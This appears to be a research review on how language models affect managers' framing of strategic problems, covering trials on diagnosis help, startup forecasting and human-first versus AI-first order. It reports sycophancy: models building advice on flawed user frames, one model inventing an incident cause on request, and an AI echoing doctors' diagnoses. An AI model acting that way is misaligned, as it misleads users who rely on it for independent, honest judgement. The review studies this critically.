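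Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored all 90 answers from 1 to 5. The average score for respecting the constraints of the task rose from 3.15 with three ambiguities to 4.53 with none. The score for how easily a manager could act on the advice did not change significantly. The researchers conclude that a model's advice looks ready to carry out even when it rests on guesses. This finding depends on the AI judge. Sixteen practising managers also scored ten of the answers. Their average ratings followed the judge's fairly well overall, but not clearly on how easy the advice was to act on, because both gave high scores to nearly everything.

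The managers gave the answers an average of 4.66 for respecting constraints, while the AI judge gave them 3.20. Either the judge was too strict or the managers overlooked broken constraints. The managers' ratings also correlated weakly with one another (0.16 on average), although uniformly high scores leave little room for a strong correlation. Managers who differ this much about the same answers cannot rely on their impression that an answer is sound.

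Models can point out gaps when someone asks them to. In another part of the experiment, the researchers gave four models a list of four kinds of ambiguity, with examples, and had them name the three kinds present in each scenario. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right in 95.6 percent of its answers, Claude 4.5 Sonnet in 92.2 percent, GPT-5.1 in 87.8 percent and DeepSeek 3.2 in 83.3 percent. These figures flatter the models. A model that names three kinds out of four can make only one mistake per scenario, so a random guess gets all three right a quarter of the time and two of the three otherwise:

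1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 2/3 = 0.75

Chance would therefore give 75 percent. The results correspond to 26 of 30 scenarios without a mistake for Gemini and 15 of 30 for DeepSeek, compared with seven or eight by chance. The better models clearly had some ability to find what was missing. But a manager who asks an ordinary question does not give the model a list of possible gaps or say how many there are.

### Agreement with the user's frame

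Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user's stated view regardless of its merit. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* traces it to a stage of training in which people rate a model's answers. Raters tend to prefer answers that confirm what they already believe, so the training rewards agreement. McBride credits the same kind of training with making models repeat fewer common falsehoods, though it may also make them more likely to repeat the user's mistakes.

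Earlier studies that the paper reviews suggest why models are especially likely to agree with a user's view of a business problem. Ranaldi and Pucci found that models deferred to users on matters of opinion but kept to their answers on objective tasks. A disagreement about what is wrong with a company is more like a matter of opinion. Turpin and colleagues found that models made up reasoning to support a conclusion the user had supplied, so the arguments a model gives when it agrees add little support for the user's view.

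The researchers then gave the four models three instructions with deliberate flaws.

| Instruction | Accepted it | Noted the flaw but tried to comply | Challenged it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat 100 users in the first month as "broad market adoption" of a product meant to relieve loneliness worldwide | GPT-5.1, Gemini, DeepSeek | | Claude |
| Move half of all bottle customers to tubes and keep bottle sales at 100 percent | DeepSeek | GPT-5.1 | Gemini, Claude |
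| Invent a cause for an incident so that the report is ready on time | DeepSeek | | GPT-5.1, Gemini, Claude |

Twelve responses are too few to rank the models. The second instruction is debatable because a firm could replace the bottle customers it loses with new ones. GPT-5.1's attempt to redefine the goals may therefore have been sensible. The first instruction most resembles a wrong frame because it misstates what would count as success, and three of the four models built their advice on it. Like the retailer's cost frame, it is arithmetically possible and requires nothing dishonest.

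A model may work within the user's frame because it is sycophantic, because the user asked it to, or because it lacks the information needed to detect that the frame is wrong. To separate these explanations, a researcher could give a model the same facts with and without the user's opinion. If the diagnosis changed to match the opinion, the opinion must have caused the change.

### Two questions from the retailer

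Suppose one of the retailer's managers writes, "Our yearly profit fell from 10 million to 4 million. What is wrong?" The model, which has not seen the accounts, might list rising costs, weak marketing and online competition as causes, and recommend a review of suppliers and a loyalty scheme. The manager knows that costs have risen, so the answer sounds well informed. But it leaves out the new product line because the manager's question didn't mention it.

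Mentioning the line might not be enough. If the manager asks whether to keep it, a model with the preferences that Romasanta and colleagues found could recommend patience and a more distinctive brand, because this is the long-term choice and keeps the firm exploring. That would be good advice for many young products, but this one will never do better, and keeping it costs the retailer 4 million a year.

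Now suppose the manager writes, "Our costs are too high. How can we save 2 million?" The model could respond with a well-ordered savings plan in which every item is sound but that does not address the new line. The manager might also take the plan as outside confirmation that costs are the problem, although that idea came from the question. Asking another model the same question would not make the confirmation independent. Similarly, a physician who types in a wrong diagnosis may get it back with supporting reasons.

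A manager who pasted in a breakdown of profit by product line would probably get a much better answer to either question, since the breakdown would show the 4 million loss. But people choose which facts to include based on what they think the problem is, so a manager who believes in the cost frame will send the supplier invoices.

### Where models match people, and whether their limits will last

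Other evidence favours the models. In 2024, Csaszar and colleagues found that language models could write business plans that competed with those of entrepreneurs and could evaluate strategies about as well as investors. Models have improved a great deal since then. However, a plan can appeal to investors and still address the wrong problem, so the study is better evidence about strategies than about the frames behind them.

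People and models also make different mistakes. *Can LLMs Aid Analogical Reasoning for Strategic Decisions?*, an exploratory study from INSEAD, asked both to match past cases to new problems. People often overlooked a valid analogy but rarely applied a wrong one. Models missed no valid analogies but added false ones that sounded coherent. Suppose four of twenty past cases have the same underlying cause as the retailer's trouble. A manager who recalls only one of the four misses three useful cases but suggests no misleading ones. A model that lists ten cases, including all four, finds everything useful, but the other six are misleading.

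The working paper suggests that models should propose analogies and people should judge them. That would suit a manager who knows only one industry. But the people in the study rarely misapplied analogies they had chosen themselves. They might be worse at rejecting six plausible ones that a model has written up.

McBride is more pessimistic about tasks that resemble framing. One is finding the best explanation for a puzzling observation, where McBride argues that models fall far behind people because they depend on patterns they have seen before. *Mean Articulation Machines* cites an early benchmark on which 2020 models scored about 45 percent, 2025 models about 72 percent, and people 96 percent. Across more than a dozen such tests, it puts the best models 20 to 30 percent behind people.

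A rise from 45 to 72 percent in five years is evidence against a fixed limit set by the design of language models. McBride proposes leaving out the tests on which models come closest to people, because the models' training data probably contained similar problems. That may be right, but if every success is attributed to familiarity, no test result could contradict the theory. The figures are also from 2025 or earlier, and newer models reason considerably better. The argument from frequency is more convincing as an account of what a model writes by default than as a limit on what it can write when a user supplies the facts and asks for rival explanations.

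Shin and colleagues tested GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and the study of ambiguous scenarios tested four models from 2025, so their scores do not measure how well the models of late 2026 frame problems. *GENSTRAT* (2026) includes recent models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, but it scores strategic reasoning, and a model can reason well about a badly stated problem. A direct test would give current models business cases whose cause is known but not obvious, state a wrong frame in half of the prompts, and count how often the models still found the cause.

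## What experiments show when AI helps to frame a strategic problem

The case for caution depends on the claim that AI help during problem formulation changes what people search for. Three randomised trials bear on this claim. In the first, business students could use a language model at different stages of the same task. In the second, people assessed two startups with or without a chatbot, and the researchers already knew which startup had succeeded. The third compared ChatGPT with a short training in causal reasoning. The results seem to conflict, because AI help made students' options less strategic in one trial but broadened people's view of a business in another.

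### Help with the diagnosis, or only with the options

Kim, Lin and Wu (2024), in *LLMs in Strategic Decision Making*, registered the plan for a trial at INSEAD on the day it was due to start. MBA students would read a short case about a firm with falling profits, as part of a class exercise. Everyone would write down what had caused the decline, list all the strategic options open to the firm and say which was best. A computer would divide 336 students into three equal groups, balanced by gender and by experience in consulting:

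- 112 would work without a language model.
- 112 would identify the causes themselves and use a model only to develop options.
- 112 would use a model both to identify the causes and to develop options.

Two of the groups could use a model for options, so any difference between them beyond chance must come from the model's help with the diagnosis.

*More Ideas, Less Strategic Focus* reports that, among 305 students, those who had an AI model listed more options than those who did not. But "strategic focus" fell when the model also helped with the diagnosis, and not when it helped only with later steps. INSEAD's public summary gives the direction of these effects but not their size, and it does not define strategic focus. The closest outcome in the registered plan is the number or share of options that are strategic rather than operational, which two coders were to judge without knowing which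 group a student was in.

It matters whether the number of strategic options fell or only their share. Suppose a student working alone lists four options, two of them strategic, and a student using a model lists eight, three of them strategic. The share falls from 50 percent to 37.5 percent, but the second student has thought of more strategic options. A manager who read the whole list would lose only time. If the number fell from two to one, however, the list might be missing an option that could have saved the firm.

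Two other differences between the plan and the paper are less serious. The paper reports on 31 fewer students than planned (9 percent), which is unremarkable for a class exercise unless most of the missing students came from one group. The paper also describes the more limited kind of help as including help with evaluating options, which the plan does not mention.

With about 100 students in each group, the trial had an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations, so it could have missed a smaller loss of strategic focus among students who used the model only for options. The plan also lists more than ten main outcomes. If ten independent measures had no true effect, the chance that at least one would look significant at the usual 5 percent level is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 percent. However, Kim and colleagues had named the split between strategic and operational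 options before they saw any data, so they did not find it by searching through the results.

### Why anchoring is only one explanation

The researchers propose that when a model helps formulate a problem, its help creates "cognitive anchors that bind subsequent search". They describe their approach as abductive, meaning they started from the result and looked for the explanation that best accounted for it. Researchers often find good hypotheses this way, and anchoring fits what the chess experiments suggest about first ideas. But comparing the three groups cannot distinguish anchoring from other explanations.

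The model's diagnosis may have anchored its later suggestions without anchoring the student's own thinking. When someone asks a model for causes and then for options in the same conversation, the model bases the options partly on its earlier diagnosis. If it has attributed the problem to high costs, it will probably suggest ways to cut them. A student who copied those suggestions would hand in a list of operational options without having become attached to any frame.

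Students who got help with the diagnosis may also have made less effort afterwards. The plan is to record the time each student took and use a mathematics question to measure mental load, which could help test this. Or perhaps the model's diagnosis was right. If the firm's problem was operational, a list with fewer strategic options would suit it better.

A more direct test would have people read a model's diagnosis and then list options without a model's help. Some would read that costs were too high and others that the firm was in the wrong business. If each group's options followed the diagnosis it had read, even when the case contained evidence against it, the effect would have to come from the readers themselves. Nety Wu, one of the three researchers, still regards the broader question as open, and says in an interview with the Strategic Management Society that she wants to learn when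 AI helps people think more strategically and when it might do the opposite.

### Breadth, depth and consensus

To compare frames written with and without AI, researchers need to measure them. Csaszar and Laureiro-Martínez proposed three measures in 2018. *AI-Augmented Strategic Decision-Making Under Time Constraints* (Kanis, Mann and Stumpf-Wollersheim, 2026) applied them to people who used a chatbot. Participants listed the pros and cons of two startups, and the researchers sorted each item into one of ten categories: industry structure, market size, imitability and time to market, costs, operations, value to customers, matters outside the market, marketing, business model, and funding.

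Breadth is the number of different categories a person uses, with a maximum of 20, ten for each startup. Depth is the total number of items divided by breadth. Someone who mentions a large home market, a large foreign market and fierce competition has listed three items in two categories, which gives a breadth of 2 and a depth of 1.5. Kanis and colleagues argue that adding depth is easier than adding breadth, because a person who has just thought of the home market needs little effort to think of foreign ones, while thinking of competitors requires a change of subject.

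Consensus measures how close a person's frame is to the average frame of all participants. If x is the person's value for a category and m is the average value, then:

consensus = −(|x₁ − m₁| + |x₂ − m₂| + … + |x₂₀ − m₂₀|)

A score nearer to zero means closer agreement with the crowd. As a simplified example, suppose ten people write about one startup and there are only two categories. Eight people write only about customers and two write only about funding, so the average is 0.8 for customers and 0.2 for funding. Each of the eight gets a score of −(0.2 + 0.2) = −0.4. Each of the other two gets −(0.8 + 0.8) = −1.6, even though those two agree with each other completely.

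None of these measures shows whether a frame is right. For example, the retailer's managers could list considerations in all ten categories without asking how much money the new product line was losing.

### More than twice the breadth, similar forecasts

Kanis and colleagues analysed the answers of 348 people they had recruited online, all with some experience making business strategy decisions. Each watched two pitch videos from the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. Vitaloop, which made a water-filter bottle, later raised its money, delivered on time and sold through ordinary retailers. Tidee, which made a device for charging and storage at power sockets, failed at all three. Participants listed pros and cons as an investor would, gave each a weight from 0 to 7, and then said which startup they expected to do better.

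The researchers randomly assigned people to work alone or with a chatbot based on GPT-4o, which they had checked for prior knowledge of the two startups. They also gave some people only three minutes per startup, including the video.

| | Alone, no limit | Chatbot, no limit | Alone, three minutes | Chatbot, three minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 87 | 85 | 105 | 71 |
| Breadth | 4.10 | 9.42 | 3.23 | 4.15 |
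| Depth | 2.39 | 1.59 | 2.43 | 1.48 |
| Consensus | −1.01 | −2.00 | −0.87 | −1.23 |
| Items on matters other than customers and markets | 17% | 42% | 13% | 30% |
| Chose the startup that succeeded | 62% | 66% | 54% | 65% |

With no time limit, people used about two categories for each startup when they worked alone and nearly five with the chatbot. Multiplying average breadth by average depth gives a rough list length, which rose from about 10 items to about 15, so people wrote less about each category but more altogether. Under the time limit, the same calculation gives about eight items without the chatbot and six with it, so consulting it may have taken time that people needed for writing.

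The chatbot also changed which subjects people wrote about. Without it, they wrote mostly about what customers would like, which is easy to see in a pitch video. Using the chatbot more than doubled the share of items on subjects such as competition, costs and funding. This suggests that AI doesn't always narrow people's thinking. A hurried investor may well benefit from a reminder to consider competitors that the founder hasn't mentioned.

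However, the chatbot's instructions explain at least part of these changes. The researchers had told it to answer any request for pros and cons with ten of each, one per category, and to suggest a weight for every item. Someone who copied the full lists for both startups would have 40 items in 20 categories, which is the highest possible breadth but a depth of only 2, lower than the average for people who worked alone.

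These instructions also mean that the frame's main categories came from strategy researchers. The trial tests what happens when a chatbot gives people a framework, and a manager who asks an ordinary model about a startup might not get those ten categories. A framework can have similar effects without a chatbot. *Discovering Alternative Strategies*, an INSEAD working paper, reports four randomised experiments with 1,033 MBA students and executives and 1,000 managers. Frameworks led people to consider a broader range of strategic alternatives and organise them better, but also made different people's alternatives more alike. The benefits weakened when people had to divide their attention among several frameworks. If Kanis and colleagues had given another group the ten categories on paper, the comparison would have shown what the chatbot itself added.

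The fall in consensus also has two possible meanings. People with the chatbot may have developed more individual views, as Kanis and colleagues interpret it, or the chatbot may have moved them all towards the same new considerations. The measure can't distinguish between the two because it compares each person with the average of everyone, including those who worked alone. Chatbot users could be far from that average and still resemble one another, like the two people who wrote only about funding. The result does count against the idea that the chatbot pushed people towards the most obvious view of a startup. To find out whether its users also differed more from one another, the researchers would have to compare them directly.

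None of this led to clearly better forecasts. Among people without a time limit, 62 percent of those working alone and 66 percent of those with the chatbot chose the right startup, compared with 50 percent expected from random guessing. The difference between the groups is not statistically significant. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 11 percentage points worse with the chatbot to 18 points better, so the trial does not rule out a considerable harm or benefit. Participants also rated each startup's chance of success, and people with the chatbot did slightly worse on that measure (0.13 compared with 0.16, on a scale from −1 to 1), though this difference was not significant either.

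The gap was larger under the time limit, at 54 percent without the chatbot and 65 percent with it, but again not significant. The researchers excluded 37 percent of the people who had both a chatbot and a time limit, compared with fewer than 8 percent in each of the other groups. If the excluded people were those who coped worst, 65 percent is too favourable. With everyone included, it falls to 61 percent.

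The trial's best evidence that early AI help can be useful comes from a second pair of startups, a milk frother that succeeded and an electric wagon that failed. When Kanis and colleagues repeated the experiment with this pair, most results were similar, but this time the chatbot significantly improved forecasts under the time limit. A trial would need many more than two pairs to rule out luck, because a chatbot that happened to favor simple kitchen and outdoor products would have done well on both.

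### What people remember of an AI-assisted frame

Using the chatbot had drawbacks that the forecasts do not reflect. Participants felt less ownership of their lists and decisions. On a seven-point scale, the average ownership rating fell from 5.59 to 4.96 without a time limit and from 5.16 to 4.45 with one. Participants also felt more overloaded with information, and they reported more time pressure even without a time limit. Those who used the chatbot under a time limit reported more pressure than any other group.

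People who had used the chatbot also recalled fewer of the points they had written themselves than people who had worked alone. Without a time limit, chatbot users recalled an average of 1.68 of their own points, compared with 1.90 for people who had worked alone. Under the time limit, the averages were 1.44 and 1.99. Chatbot users remembered the chatbot's points even less well than their own. Having a longer list to remember may explain part of the loss without a time limit, but it cannot easily explain the larger loss under the time limit, where the lists were probably shorter.

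These losses matter more for a strategic problem than for a quick forecast. The retailer's managers would have to defend their frame to the board and, months later, recognise a sales figure that contradicted it. They could do neither well if they had forgotten why they believed it. Kanis and colleagues warn of shallow "copy-and-paste representations" for this reason. But managers may abandon a frame more easily if they feel less attached to it, and the trial ended too soon to show which effect is stronger. A written record would also offset some of the forgetting.

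### ChatGPT and training in causal reasoning

*Training novices to think, or giving them LLMs?* (Asirvatham, Betti and colleagues, 2026) compared AI help with a short training in causal reasoning. The trial took place in November 2025 with 1,053 first-year students of economics, finance and management at Bocconi University in Milan. Some received the training, some had access to ChatGPT with GPT-4o, some had both, and the rest had neither.

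The training was a game of 12 questions about policies in an imaginary city, with worked examples and feedback. It taught students to lay out a chain from cause to effect, explain the mechanism behind each link, and state when a claim would fail. Students without the training answered the same questions but got no explanations. Then everyone wrote about 180 words of advice to the university on how to make alumni more aware of its branded merchandise and more likely to use it.

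Three trained raters, chosen from a pool of 20 master's students, scored each answer from 1 to 5 without knowing how its author had worked. Students with neither ChatGPT nor training averaged 2.24, and ChatGPT added 0.83 points, or 0.86 after adjustment for differences between the groups. Researchers also used language models to measure other features of the answers. The table gives the adjusted effects in standard deviations, compared with students who had neither aid. The last column gives the total effect of having both aids, which is the sum of their separate effects and the extra effect of combining them.

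| Feature of the answer | ChatGPT only | Training only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters' score | +1.02 | −0.13 | +0.99 |
| Number of ideas | +0.71 | +0.11 | +1.04 |
| Variety of ideas within the answer | +0.12 | +0.55 | +0.65 |
| Distance from other students' ideas | −0.05 | +0.47 | +0.47 |
| Coherent logic | +0.45 | +0.15 | +1.08 |
| Explanation of mechanisms | −0.02 | +0.55 | +0.83 |
| Falsifiability | +0.03 | +0.85 | +1.07 |

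In this trial, ChatGPT increased the number of ideas by about two per student, but it hardly changed how varied those ideas were or how much they differed from other students' ideas. The training hardly changed the number of ideas but made them more varied and more different from other students' ideas, and ChatGPT did not prevent the increase in variety.

The result on falsifiability bears most directly on frames. The researchers defined falsifiability as how clearly an answer specifies what would show its claims to be wrong. Their example of a good answer predicts that a premium range will raise purchases by 30 percent within six months, but not among recent graduates on low salaries, so a reader knows what to check. ChatGPT alone made answers more coherent but not more falsifiable. Students who had both aids wrote the most falsifiable answers.

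Among answers that were otherwise alike, raters gave lower scores to those that were more falsifiable and to those with more unusual ideas. Scores fell by about 0.3 points for each standard deviation of distance between an answer's ideas and the rest. The scoring rules help explain these results. To get the top mark for awareness, an answer had to combine several ways of reaching former students with several memorable tactics. Answers with more ideas were more likely to do this, and ChatGPT increased the number of ideas more than any other feature of the answers' content. ChatGPT's users still scored 0.36 points higher after the researchers allowed for the number and variety of ideas, the reasoning and the writing style. Their answers were also more similar to advice that a marketing professor, a manager of the merchandise shop and an expert former student had each written without AI.

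ChatGPT was therefore useful for this task, where the university had already framed the problem. In the case, former students bought very little and the university wanted them to buy more. A student who questioned that frame by asking whether the university should be selling hoodies to executives at all would probably have received a low mark. The trial shows how AI affects solutions within a given frame but provides little evidence about how it affects the choice of frame.

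The estimates also look more precise than they are. The researchers assigned 13 whole classes to the different conditions, only three or four to each. But they calculated the margins of error from 50 smaller clusters, formed by splitting each class by students' native language and type of secondary school. If a better teacher or a worse time slot raised or lowered the scores of a whole class, the true margins would be wider. ChatGPT's large effect on the score would probably still be distinguishable from zero, but the small negative effect of training might not be.

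It is also uncertain whether the training has lasting value. Students wrote their answers straight after the game, and those who had received the training were also reminded to use it. Asirvatham and colleagues infer that people keep using a learned skill even when ChatGPT is available, but their trial supports this only within a single class and with a recent reminder.

### OpenAI's part in the trial

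OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, helped to produce this evidence. Of the twelve authors, two were affiliated with the company, one had worked there during the project, and one contributed as a paid contractor. Renda's *Better evaluations with ChatGPT. Critical thinking broadens ideas*, Bocconi's own article about the trial, describes it as a collaboration between the university and OpenAI. It quotes OpenAI's vice president of education, who calls the study an "encouraging glimpse" of what AI and training in critical thinking can do together.

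OpenAI has an interest in good news about ChatGPT in education. The study's design offers some protection against bias, since the researchers registered their plan in advance and the human raters did not know who had used ChatGPT. The paper also reports findings unfavorable to ChatGPT, such as its failure to make ideas more varied. But GPT-5, another OpenAI model, scored the answers for logic, mechanisms and falsifiability, and it may give higher scores to text in the style of a related model, which could have inflated ChatGPT's effect on coherent logic. This is less likely to explain the effects of the training, which did not depend on ChatGPT.

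In the summary of a version from the Centre for Economic Policy Research, Asirvatham and colleagues describe having both aids as a net benefit because at least one improves each outcome and neither harms any. The results in the August 2026 paper are less favourable. Training alone lowered the raters' score by 0.11 points, which was significant after adjustment in the researchers' own test. The reduction is small and may reflect the raters' standards more than the students' ideas, but the claim that neither aid harms any outcome is too strong.

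### How a broader frame can be less strategic

The INSEAD trial and the one by Kanis and colleagues appear to conflict largely because they measured different things. Breadth is the number of categories a list of options covers, whereas strategic focus seems to depend on whether the options are strategic or operational, so a list can score well on one and badly on the other.

Suppose one of the retailer's managers, working alone, suggests closing the new product line, selling it or handing it to a partner. All three options are strategic and belong to one category, the business model, so the list has a breadth of 1 and a depth of 3. Another manager uses a language model and suggests six options: cheaper suppliers, less stock, a loyalty card, free returns, a cheaper bank loan and closing the new line. Each belongs to a different category, so the list has a breadth of 6 and a depth of 1, but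 only closing the line is strategic.

The second list looks more thorough and contains the option that the firm needs most. Whether the firm benefits depends on which option the managers pick, and neither measure records that. If they treat all six suggestions as equally promising, they may start with the loyalty card because nobody objects to it. This may also be why Kanis and colleagues found a large change in breadth but little change in forecasts. Adding eight minor considerations to two decisive ones doesn't change people's choice if they weigh all ten correctly, and makes it worse if they don't.

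The trials also gave people different kinds of help. INSEAD's students could ask a model what had gone wrong with a firm, the startup chatbot worked through categories that researchers had chosen, and Bocconi's students received a problem that was already defined. So only the INSEAD trial tests AI help with diagnosis. Its result gives the premise limited support, because help at that stage changed the mix of options in a way that help with options alone did not. The trial by Kanis and colleagues shows that the mix need not become narrower, at least when someone has designed the AI's framework carefully.

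A change in what people consider does not necessarily leave them worse off. Only Kanis and colleagues compared people's judgements with what later happened to real businesses, and they found no significant difference in their main experiment. Bocconi's raters scored advice that nobody had carried out. The two trials for which the model is reported both used GPT-4o. A current model might give people a better diagnosis, but they might also be less inclined to question it.

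Under the INSEAD trial's registered plan, students also had to choose the best option, and the researchers would record whether it meant continuing the firm's strategy, expanding or leaving the business. INSEAD's public summary does not report these choices. If students who got help with the diagnosis listed fewer strategic options but made the same final choices as everyone else, the loss of strategic focus would matter much less.

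## Thinking before seeing the AI's frame

A person using a language model to help with a problem can write down a frame before seeing the AI's (human-first) or read the AI's frame before forming one (AI-first). None of the three business trials compared these orders. INSEAD's came closest, but under its plan the students who diagnosed the firm's problem alone would never see the model's diagnosis. The evidence on order comes from an essay task about polluted water and two studies of medical diagnosis, one of them in dogs.

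### Ten minutes or thirty

In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) asked 393 people to imagine sitting on a city council. A company had contaminated the local water and offered to deal with the damage if the city dropped its lawsuits and future claims. Participants had to write an essay explaining whether they would accept the offer. They had seven documents of uneven quality, including a map of the contamination, a leaked estimate of the cleanup costs and an interview with the company's founder on his 90th birthday.

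Some participants had 10 minutes and others had 30. In a pilot without a time limit, people took about 20. The researchers also randomly varied when participants could use a GPT-4o-based chatbot that had all the documents. An essay earned a point for each valid argument it made from a list prepared in advance, each reference to a document and each judgement of a document's trustworthiness. It lost a point for each fabrication, repetition or writing error.

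| Access to the chatbot | Score with 10 minutes | Score with 30 minutes | Gain from extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First third of the time | 3.80 | 4.51 | 0.71 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 | 1.22 |
| Last third of the time | 1.86 | 5.77 | 3.91 |
| None | 2.75 | 5.76 | 3.01 |

People who had the chatbot from the start wrote better essays when given 10 minutes, but people who started alone scored higher when given 30. This interaction between chatbot access and time was statistically significant (p < 0.001).

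Comparisons between individual groups provide weaker evidence. With 10 minutes, both groups that had the chatbot from the start did significantly better than the group that got it late, but not significantly better than the group without it. With 30 minutes, no two groups differed significantly. The paper's abstract states that access from the start "impaired" performance when time was sufficient, but these tests don't show that.

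They also do not show that the order was unimportant. With 30 minutes, the two groups that started alone averaged 5.77 and the other two averaged 4.61. That difference of about 1.2 points is nearly three times its standard error of roughly 0.4, the amount by which chance typically shifts it. This would be fairly strong evidence if the researchers had planned to pool the groups this way, but a comparison chosen after seeing the results deserves less weight.

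Comparing the early group with the late group best isolates the effect of order. When participants had 30 minutes, both groups had the chatbot for 10 minutes and worked without it for 20, so they differed only in which came first. The early group scored 1.26 points lower. Its members had plenty of time to think for themselves after losing access to the chatbot, but they seem to have made little use of that time.

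Records of what participants did suggest why. Zhi and colleagues counted the arguments in each essay that had not appeared in the chatbot's replies. Groups with 30 minutes had more of these than groups with 10, by 2.10 with no access and 1.80 with late access, but by only 0.28 with early access and 0.07 with continuous access. People with continuous access also consulted fewer documents while writing (2.42 on average, against 3.63 for people without the chatbot). People with early access typically asked the chatbot to confirm facts or summarise documents, and most did not ask it to make the decision, so even modest help may have directed their attention.

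The researchers interpret this as anchoring on early thoughts. But reduced effort would produce much the same result, because a person who has read a good summary may feel the work is nearly done. People who had the chatbot throughout the 30 minutes also remembered the main ideas of about two of the seven documents, compared with three for people who worked alone. Either anchoring or reduced effort could explain this difference too.

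### What late access added

Late access did not raise essay scores above those of people with no chatbot, but it made the essays more balanced. The researchers measured one-sidedness as the difference between the number of arguments for and against the company's offer, so an essay with five arguments against and one in favour would score 4. Among people given 30 minutes, those with late access averaged 3.42 and those without access averaged 4.41, a significant difference, although both groups gave about the same number of arguments.

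One participant in the late group read the documents, decided, wrote an essay and then asked the chatbot whether the city should accept. The reply listed points on both sides, and the participant added to the essay that accepting would bring immediate financial relief. Of the 48 people in this group, 15 made their essays less one-sided while they had the chatbot.

This is some of the best evidence for the second half of the human-first order, consulting the AI after committing to a position. Without the chatbot, people given 30 minutes were more one-sided than people given 10, so the extra time mostly gave them more arguments for the side they had already taken. Consulting the chatbot afterwards partly corrected this. But a balanced essay can still end in a bad decision, and the task had no correct answer to check against.

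Participants also rated their own critical thinking, and these ratings hardly differed between the groups. A manager who feels that seeing the AI's frame early did no harm may therefore be mistaken.

The council's problem came with a frame, since the question was whether to accept one offer. The experiment shows how order affects the search for arguments within that frame, but it didn't test how order affects the choice of a frame. Another limitation is that a language model marked the essays, though one of the researchers marked 100 by hand and agreed with it on about 95 percent of the decisions about whether an argument was present. Zhi and colleagues cite two earlier experiments with similar results. In one, students learned more mathematics from a model's explanations if they had tried the problems first. In the other, writers who used a model throughout had ideas that were less original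 than those of writers who used it only in the second half.

### When doctors did as well or better with the AI first

In medicine, seeing the AI's analysis first has worked better. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 doctors up to six written cases to diagnose in an hour. The doctors used a version of GPT-4 instructed to work as a diagnostic partner. One group of 27 saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. The other 43 first answered with the help of ordinary sources such as Google and medical reference works, then pasted the case and their answers into the system, read its reply, and revised or kept their answers.

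Other doctors marked the answers without knowing who had written them, scoring the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the next steps. Doctors averaged 85 percent with the AI first and 82 percent with the AI second. The second group had averaged 75 percent before seeing the AI's answers. Both scores were significantly higher than 75 percent, but the difference between them was not significant, with a confidence interval from about 2 points in favour of the human-first order to 8 points in favour of AI-first.

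The AI-first group scored 8.9 percent better on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that matter most to a patient, and this difference was significant. It was one of several secondary results in a study that the researchers call exploratory. They also assigned whole sessions of up to five doctors to one order or the other, which makes the estimate less certain than the number of cases suggests. Still, the result counts against any general rule that people should think first.

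A likely reason is that the AI was better at the task than the doctors. On its own it averaged 87 percent, while they averaged 75. When an adviser is right that much more often, a tendency to follow its advice does more good than harm. The written cases may also have favoured the AI because someone had already gathered the relevant facts, which is seldom true of strategic problems.

### A second opinion that was not independent

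The human-first order had another disadvantage in this trial, because the AI received each case and the doctor's answers in the same message. The researchers had instructed it to analyse the case first, but they suspected from the transcripts that it was using the answers anyway.

To check whether the AI's analysis was independent, the researchers took 29 cases from each group, drawn from the same two patient histories. They compared the AI's analysis with the three diagnoses that doctors in the second-opinion group had written. All three appeared in the AI's list in 48 percent of cases (14 of 29) when it had seen them, and in 3 percent (1 of 29) when it had seen only the patient's history. The recommended next steps overlapped completely in 52 percent and 24 percent of cases, respectively.

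The sample is small, the researchers planned this comparison only after noticing the pattern, and another language model judged whether two diagnoses meant the same thing. But the difference, 14 against 1, is large and fits the broader tendency of models to agree with users. Telling a model to ignore an opinion may therefore not be enough.

Despite the overlap, the AI could still add ideas of its own. It listed five possible diagnoses, so it could repeat all three of the doctor's and still offer two others. After doctors in this group read its reply, their marks for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 of 146 cases and fell in 12. Everett and colleagues did not test whether a second opinion would have helped more if the AI had never seen the doctor's answers, so their result may understate how much the human-first order can help.

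### Radiologists who kept their first answer

An experiment from before language-model chatbots were widely used shows another way thinking first can fail. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to examine 40 X-rays of dogs and say which of 33 possible findings were present in each. An image-recognition system marked the findings it scored as likely. Eleven radiologists saw these marks together with the X-ray. The other eight gave provisional answers before seeing the marks and could then change them.

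Committing first made the radiologists less likely to agree with the AI, whether its advice was good or bad. When the AI marked a finding as present, radiologists who had committed first reported it 65 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for those who saw the mark at once. The table shows accuracy on findings that radiologists usually agree about, for which the researchers had the most reliable answers to check against.

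| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the AI's marks at once | 96% | 62% |
| Committed first | 94% | 66% |

These differences are small for a study with 19 participants. If they are real, committing first lowers accuracy by 2 points when the AI is right and raises it by 4 when the AI is wrong, so it improves overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than a third of the time. This AI was right on 94 percent of all findings. Overall, the radiologists who saw its marks at once were slightly more accurate, at 91 percent compared with 90, but the difference was not significant.

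The eight radiologists who committed to a judgement before seeing the AI's marks rarely changed their minds, revising only 70 of 10,560 judgements. Even where they disagreed with the AI, they revised only about 5 percent. They also tended to find the AI less useful. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that people prefer to avoid the effort of reopening a finished analysis. Thinking first did not take longer overall, perhaps because these radiologists spent so little time on the AI's marks.

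The doctors in the trial by Everett and colleagues revised their answers far more often than the radiologists did. Their AI gave reasons and could comment on each of a doctor's diagnoses, while the radiologists saw only a mark and a percentage. The doctors also had to state whether they were keeping or changing their answers. Neither study tested whether these two features caused the additional revisions, but both are worth including in a human-first procedure.

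### When thinking first pays: a calculation

An invented example shows how these results can fit together. Suppose every problem has one right frame. A language model finds it with probability 0.6, and a manager working alone finds it with probability 0.5, independently of the model.

In the AI-first order, assume that the manager always keeps a right frame from the model. When the model's frame is wrong, the manager escapes it and finds the right one with probability 0.1. The chance of ending up with the right frame is:

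0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.64

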